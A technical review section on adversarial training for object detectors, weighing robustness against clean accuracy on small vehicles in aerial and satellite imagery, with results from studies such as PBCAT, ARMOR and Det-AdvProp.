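Adversarial training complicates the choice of loss because it uses the loss twice, first to find the perturbation and then to update the model. A developer could give small objects more weight when searching for the perturbation, so that they face stronger attacks, and still favour large objects when updating the model. No published study appears to have tested size weighting separately in each step.

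### Robust training needs more data

Adversarial training also needs more examples than ordinary training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that even in a simple data model, learning a robust classifier can take far more samples than learning an ordinary one. The result holds for any training algorithm and any type of model, and they found a similar gap in experiments on image datasets.

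The template from the perturbation-budget section gives a rough idea of why. A pixel with a contrast of 12 has only 4 left after an attack with ε = 8. To estimate that remaining signal with the same relative precision, training has to cut the noise to a third, which takes nine times as many examples. At ε = 4 it takes just over twice as many. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a more formal version, in which the signal-to-noise ratio under attack can never exceed the ordinary one.

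Labelled overhead images are often scarce. According to *ARMOR*, the aerial defence paper, aerial detection datasets often contain only hundreds to tens of thousands of images, and adversarial training becomes less stable with so little data. Each site has its own altitude, camera angle and lighting, so someone has to label a new set of images by hand. (*ARMOR* avoids adversarial training for this reason.)

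Counting images can exaggerate the shortage of small objects. AI-TOD has 28,036 images but 700,621 objects, about 25 per image, while COCO's training set has 860,001 objects at about 7 per image. But objects in the same image share a sensor, a season and a type of ground, so a detector learns less from 25 cars in one car park than from 25 cars in different places. Box matching further reduces the number of useful examples. At 0.72 positive anchors per object, AI-TOD's labels yield only about 500,000 positive examples for the first stage of a standard Faster R-CNN, and the tiniest vehicles are the least likely to provide one.

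## What reduces the loss on small objects?

A stronger, adversarially pre-trained backbone has the best-documented effect on small objects. Together with a lighter head, it raised an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN's AP on small objects in clean COCO images from 13.1 to 19.6, still below the 24.3 that a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone reaches with normal training. The evidence for the other remedies covers only clean images or pools objects of all sizes, and most of it comes from everyday photographs.

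### Stronger backbones

Li and colleagues improved their COCO detectors in three steps. They started with a ResNet-50 already adversarially trained on ImageNet, replaced it with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of similar size, and then moved computation from the head to the backbone. The table gives AP on small objects, first on clean images and then under the attack on the classification loss (ε = 4).

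| Training and backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, ResNet-50 | 24.3 / 0.0 | 26.4 / 0.1 | 19.4 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 4.1 | 12.5 / 4.8 | 10.7 / 3.9 |
| Adversarial training, adversarially pre-trained ResNet-50 | 15.0 / 5.6 | 16.4 / 6.4 | 12.5 / 5.3 |
| Adversarial training, adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt-T | 19.3 / 7.4 | 20.1 / 8.6 | 13.4 / 7.1 |
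| The same, with computation moved to the backbone | 19.6 / 7.8 | 21.2 / 9.0 | 14.4 / 6.9 |

For Faster R-CNN, switching the backbone to ConvNeXt-T helped most and narrowed the gap between object sizes, raising clean AP by 29% on small objects and 15% on large ones. FCOS gained 23% on small objects and 18% on large ones. Adversarial pre-training of ResNet-50 had widened the gap in both detectors by helping large objects more. DN-DETR, which has no fine feature map, gained less on small objects (7%) than on large ones (10%).

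The quality of the pre-training also matters. Li and colleagues compared two versions of ConvNeXt-T that were adversarially pre-trained with different recipes. Under AutoAttack, one classified 44.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly and the other 48.8%. Faster R-CNN's clean AP on small objects was 17.1 with the less robust version and 19.3 with the more robust one. This 2.2-point difference is slightly larger than the gain from adversarially pre-training ResNet-50.

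The last step lengthened one stage of ConvNeXt-T from 9 blocks to 12. To offset the added computation, it also cut the width of the Faster R-CNN and FCOS heads by a quarter and halved the number of encoder layers in DN-DETR's transformer. Small-object AP rose by at most 1.1 points on clean images, and DN-DETR's fell slightly under attack. All three detectors ran slightly faster than before.

The 24.3 baseline is probably too low for the later rows of the table, because Li and colleagues' normally trained detectors used ResNet-50, and a normally trained ConvNeXt-T detector would probably score higher on small objects. The 4.7-point gap between the best Faster R-CNN and normal training therefore likely understates the loss from adversarial training with ConvNeXt-T. Against the ResNet-50 baseline, the best version is worthwhile when more than about 38% of images are under attack, compared with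 62% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 version. Against a normally trained ConvNeXt-T, the break-even point would probably be higher than 38%.

Most of the extra computation goes into pre-training the backbone, before the detector itself is trained. Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet typically takes three to four times as long as ordinary pre-training, but several research groups have published their trained backbones, so a developer can often download one. "Free" adversarial training of the detector then takes about as much computation as normal training. Extra training on detection data does not make up for the lack of an adversarially pre-trained backbone. When Li and colleagues started from an ordinary backbone and extended adversarial training on PASCAL VOC tenfold, robustness levelled off well below what an adversarially pre-trained one gave.

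These published backbones were trained mostly on large objects. Pre-training on adversarially attacked overhead images might work better for small vehicles. Zhang, Lam and colleagues did this without labels, but they did not report results by object size.

### Gentler training and smaller budgets

A developer can also accept less robustness to get better clean accuracy. In "free" adversarial training, one way is to replay each batch of images fewer times, which gives the perturbation less time to build up. Li and colleagues tried this with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC at ε = 8. With four replays, their usual setting, the detector scored 69.7 AP50 on clean images and 32.2 under the attack on the classification loss. With two replays, it scored 75.7 and 25.7. Normal training gives 80.4 on clean images, so using two replays instead of four recovered more than half of the lost clean AP50 and kept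 about four-fifths of the robustness.

By the rough break-even calculation, the four-replay detector is better than the two-replay one only when at least about 48% of images are attacked. Six replays were worse than four on both measures. These figures are the most attractive for a user who expects attacks to be rare, but VOC objects average about 157 pixels across, and Li and colleagues did not report the effect by size.

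Lowering the budget ε is the more direct option, and it sharply reduced the loss of clean accuracy in Tsipras and colleagues' classifiers. Li and colleagues trained their COCO detectors only at ε = 4, so their results don't show how small-object AP changes with the budget.

As a rough guide, the table shows how often the detector finds the small target from the earlier worked example (4 strong pixels, 32 weak ones) after training with each budget. The last two columns compare the robust template with the ordinary one, under an attack as strong as the training budget.

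| Training budget (ε) | Clean images, robust template | Under attack, robust template | Under attack, ordinary template |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88% | – | – |
| 2 | 87% | 51% | 50% |
| 4 | 82% | 15% | 12% |
| 8 | 27% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |

A smaller budget removes almost all of the clean loss, but the robust template is then hardly better than the ordinary one. The small target is too faint for robust training to protect it at any budget in the table. But even training at ε = 8 protects the large target without any loss on clean images.

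This supports scaling the perturbation budget to object size. During training, PGD could limit changes to 2 levels inside the boxes of small objects and allow 8 elsewhere. The detector in the example would then find the small target in 87% of clean images instead of 27%. It would lose its 1.4% chance of finding the target under an attack at ε = 8, which is negligible.

Real detectors would benefit less because they compute the features for all objects with the same early layers, whereas the example uses a separate template for each size. Training at ε = 8 on large objects could still make those layers discard the faint detail needed to detect small ones. An attacker could also use the full budget on the ground around a small vehicle. Li and colleagues list adversarial training designed for small objects as future research, and a size-dependent budget would be one of the simplest versions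 to test.

### Larger inputs and image tiles

Doubling an image's width and height spreads a 15×6-pixel car over 22.5 cells at stride 4 instead of 5.6. It also enlarges the car's details into coarser patterns, which adversarially trained networks use more readily. But the detector then has to process four times as many pixels.

Satellite scenes are too large for a detector to process whole, so operators cut them into overlapping tiles. An object cut by the edge of one tile should then appear complete in the next. A scene of 10,000×10,000 pixels needs 225 tiles if each is 800 pixels wide and overlaps its neighbours by 100. It needs 1,089 if the operator instead cuts tiles 400 pixels wide with the same overlap and enlarges each to 800. At a ground sample distance of 0.3 m, an overlap of 100 pixels covers 30 m, which is ample for vehicles, but a 100 m ship would often be cut in two.

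The evidence that larger inputs help adversarially trained detectors is indirect. On PASCAL VOC, an adversarially pre-trained backbone raised AP50 under the classification attack by 13.2 points for Faster R-CNN but only 4.5 for SSD. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain to Faster R-CNN's higher input resolution, about 1000×600 pixels compared with 300×300 for SSD. But the two detectors differ in many other ways, including the feature pyramid that only Faster R-CNN had. Their COCO detectors all used the same input size, so those results don't show its effect either.

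Resizing can also weaken an attack. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, a 2025 attack that enlarges each image before perturbing it. On the enlarged images, AFOG cut the mAP of a DETR detector to 13.2. After they shrank the perturbed images back to their original size, DETR scored 66.6. An attacker limited to the original pixels may therefore do much less damage. Resizing is not a reliable defence, though, since an attacker who knows about it can allow for it when computing the perturbation.

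### Restoring fine detail

If adversarial training makes a network neglect fine patterns, a developer can try to restore some of their influence. Zhang, Weng and colleagues do this with a module inside the network. The module extracts the fine part of a feature map with a fixed high-pass filter, then subtracts that part from the original to get the coarse part. It also computes an attention map, whose weights control how much the network treats each value in the feature map as fine detail. Further layers adjust the fine part to recover useful information from it, and the module adds the result back to the coarse part. An extra term in the training loss discourages the network from concentrating on coarse patterns.

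The module reportedly matches or exceeds the robustness of earlier methods with little extra computation. But the experiments used image classifiers, so they didn't measure box placement or accuracy by object size. The module works on feature maps inside the network, so it can only restore detail that the earlier layers have passed on. To help detect tiny vehicles, it would probably have to act at stride 4 or finer, where feature maps are larger and every operation takes more computation.

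Ordinary detectors for overhead images benefit from modules that preserve fine patterns. Adversarial training may cancel these gains, because the attacker can use fine patterns too. A fair test would add one of these modules to an adversarially trained detector and measure AP_S on both clean and attacked images.

### Perturbation as data augmentation

Training on perturbed images does not have to reduce clean accuracy. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* introduces Det-AdvProp and applies it to EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors. Like Zhang and Wang's method, Det-AdvProp picks the stronger of two perturbed copies of each image, but it trains on that copy together with the clean image.

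Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer according to their average and spread. Det-AdvProp also keeps separate sets of these statistics for clean and perturbed images. After training, the developer discards the set for perturbed images, so the finished detector is no larger or slower than a normal one.

Det-AdvProp raised AP_S on clean COCO images in four of the six EfficientDet models, by between 0.3 and 1.9 points, and lowered it by 0.6 in the other two. Averaged over all six, the gain was 0.4 points on small objects and 0.9 on large ones. As a share of the starting AP, the average gain was about 1.4% for small, medium and large objects alike, so the method did not help small objects in particular.

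SET, a tiny-object detection method, perturbs feature maps instead of pixels. Its perturbations helped tiny objects slightly more than medium ones, raising AP by 3.6% and 0.9% respectively.

These results show that perturbing training images need not hurt detection of small objects. The harm in adversarial training seems to come from making the detector resist strong perturbations without clean images or separate statistics to preserve its accuracy. But neither method is a substitute for adversarial training. Det-AdvProp perturbs each image in a single step, which is much weaker than PGD. Its main robustness results concern blur, noise, weather and new datasets, where it raised mAP by up to 3.8 points. It also slows training, since each image needs about four forward and backward passes instead of one. It may still suit an operator who is more concerned about haze than about adversarial attacks.

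### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues looked for the set of attacked training images that best protects a detector. They fine-tuned COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors on PASCAL VOC 2007 training images that they had perturbed in advance with published attacks. The experiments used everyday photographs.

The attacks OSFD and EBAD complemented each other best. OSFD distorts a detector's internal features and makes it miss objects, misplace boxes and confuse classes. EBAD mainly makes it assign the wrong class. At its strongest setting (ε = 50), EBAD visibly distorts the image, but Winter and colleagues included that setting because training on stronger examples may make a detector more robust. Each photograph appeared only once in the mixed training sets, altered by a single attack. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

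| Detector | Fine-tuned on | Clean images | OSFD | EBAD (ε = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| | OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| | EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| | 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | clean images | 80.4 | 3.6 | 30.2 |
| | OSFD | 74.5 | 67.4 | 51.5 |
| | EBAD | 74.9 | 33.7 | 64.5 |
| | 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 74.3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |

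The mixture gave nearly the best protection against both attacks at once. It lowered performance on clean images by 2.8 points for YOLOv3 and 6.1 points for Faster R-CNN.

They also replaced some of the attacked training images with clean ones and concluded that a fully attacked training set is usually better. This fits the results for YOLOv3, which recovered little clean accuracy, but is less convincing for Faster R-CNN. With 25% of the training images attacked by OSFD, Faster R-CNN scored 77.8 on clean images and 58.0 under OSFD, compared with 74.5 and 67.4 when every image was attacked. By these scores, the fully attacked set is better only if more than about 26% of the images the detector will process are attacked.

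Winter and colleagues combine objects of every size in these results, so the small losses on clean images are weak evidence of how well the detectors find vehicles of 15 pixels. The robust scores may also be too high. The YOLOv3 detector fine-tuned on OSFD scored 73.5 on clean images and 73.9 on images perturbed by CAA, another of the attacks, at its mildest setting. A perturbation computed against the fine-tuned detector should not make it more accurate, so the test images were probably built against the original detectors. In that case, an attacker with access to the new weights could do much more damage. Li and colleagues' adversarially trained Faster R-CNN fell from 69.7 to 32.2 on VOC when PGD had full access to it.

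### Gains that disappear under a stronger attack

A detector's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack settings. RobustDet's AP50 under attack fell from the reported 41.5 to 0.7 when Li and colleagues kept the budget at ε = 8 and changed only the step size, from 8 to 2.

The original attack was crude because each step was as large as the whole budget, so PGD starting from the clean image could only change a pixel by −8, 0 or 8 levels. With a step of 2, it can reach intermediate values and refine the perturbation gradually. RobustDet chooses its weights using a discriminator, a part of the network that judges whether an image is clean or attacked. According to Li and colleagues, the discriminator recognised only large perturbations, and an attack with several small steps could get past it.

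Defences that filter or mask suspicious regions can fail in a similar way. In *PBCAT* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues compared ten defences of various kinds that do not use standard adversarial training. Against a printed patch, the best kept an AP50 of 64.4 on people, compared with 37.3 for an undefended detector. Against clothing covered in an adversarial pattern, none scored above 6.0, even though the two attacks were closely related.

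A claimed improvement on small objects should be backed by results from an attack that has full access to the finished detector, uses at least 20 small steps, and targets the class loss and the box loss separately. This matters more for small objects because their AP_S under attack is only 5 to 9, so even a small overestimate from a weak attack can make the result meaningless.

### Training against patches

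If an operator's main threat is a pattern on a vehicle's roof, training against patches matches that threat more closely than training against whole-image noise. PBCAT, proposed by Li, Zhu and colleagues, combines the two. It places a square patch at a random position in about half of the object boxes and divides each patch into 64 smaller squares. The attack can change pixels by up to 64 levels in the 32 squares where a change would affect the loss most. PBCAT also adds noise of up to 4 levels to the whole image.

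Li, Zhu and colleagues trained detectors on COCO, starting from an adversarially pre-trained backbone, and tested them on detecting people. The table gives the AP50 of Faster R-CNN when the attacker has full access to the model.

| Training | Clean photographs | Printed patch | Patterned clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| Whole-image adversarial training | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 |
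| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 |

Whole-image adversarial training gave Faster R-CNN some protection against patches but did not reliably protect other detectors. FCOS scored 53.9 against the printed patch with normal training, 29.9 with whole-image adversarial training and 58.0 with PBCAT. Hardening an FCOS detector against noise could therefore make it more vulnerable to a patch.

The test on clean photographs, which showed a drop of 0.8 points, is too easy to reveal the cost for small objects. Whole-image adversarial training with the method Li and colleagues developed for COCO lowered the score on this test by only 0.3 points, but the same method had cut AP50 from 62.2 to 49.3 on COCO's much harder images. PBCAT may have a similar hidden cost.

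PBCAT does have one feature that suits small objects, because it scales the patch to the size of the box. The side of the patch is about 28% of the box's diagonal:

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{5}\sqrt{w^2+h^2}$$

PBCAT's patch covers 16% of a square box, whether the object is 20 pixels wide or 200. But on a 15×6-pixel car the patch is only 4.6 pixels wide, so each of the 64 squares it is divided into would be smaller than a pixel. The patch must be at least 8 pixels wide for each square to cover a full pixel, which corresponds to a square object of 20×20 pixels. To use PBCAT on satellite images at 0.3 m per pixel, a developer would have to enlarge the images or use fewer squares. In Li, Zhu and colleagues' tests, 16 squares worked about as well as 64 against the printed patch, but less well against patterned clothing.

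### Overhead images and very little data

The aerial defence paper *ARMOR* is the only one of these studies to use overhead images. It used 780 training images from a fixed camera above a side street and 63 test images. Adversarial fine-tuning gave bad results in every setting, and the paper's method does not use it.

The method trains a YOLOv3 detector in three phases. The first is ordinary fine-tuning. In the second, the developer blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and pastes a patch of random pixels onto every car. This teaches the detector to rely on the car itself and to tolerate a patch on its roof. But the detector can also learn that anything not black is a car, so the third phase adds the original images back to the training set. The method needs no labels beyond the existing boxes.

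The team mainly measured the detector's average confidence in the cars that were present. Detectors usually report a car when their confidence reaches 0.5. The team tested one patch built against the original detector and another built with knowledge of the defence. The table also gives average precision (AP), on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Measure | Clean images | Patch built against original detector | Patch built against the defence |
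|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | confidence | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| | AP | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ARMOR | confidence | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | AP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

ARMOR gives far higher confidence than ordinary fine-tuning and loses only 0.04 on clean images, but its AP is almost the same. AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size, so even a car with a confidence of 0.14 counts as found if few false alarms score higher. In this street scene, the operator of an ordinary detector could recover most of the hidden cars by lowering the threshold. That would not work in a cluttered satellite scene, where thousands of roofs and shadows might also score 0.14. ARMOR's higher confidence would help more there, but nobody has tested it on such a scene.

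ARMOR still performed fairly well in harder conditions. The team's strongest attack lowered its confidence to 0.48, just under the threshold. On 541 drone images of a busy car park, ARMOR scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.71 under an attack designed against it, compared with 0.94 and 0.43 for ordinary fine-tuning. When the team printed a patch and fixed it to a real car, ARMOR scored 0.75 and the ordinary detector 0.38.

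Motion blur was the exception. On clean video of moving toy cars, ARMOR's confidence fell to 0.65, while the ordinary detector's stayed at 0.95. The team suspects that ARMOR relies so heavily on a car's appearance that it does worse when that appearance changes. This could also be a problem in satellite images, where a car of 15×6 pixels shows little more detail than a blurred one and the surrounding road may be among the best clues that it is a car. Blacking out the background removes that clue during most of the training. ARMOR may therefore work best on the larger vehicles in drone images, and developers should compare it with ordinary fine-tuning on the smallest clean targets before using it on satellite images.
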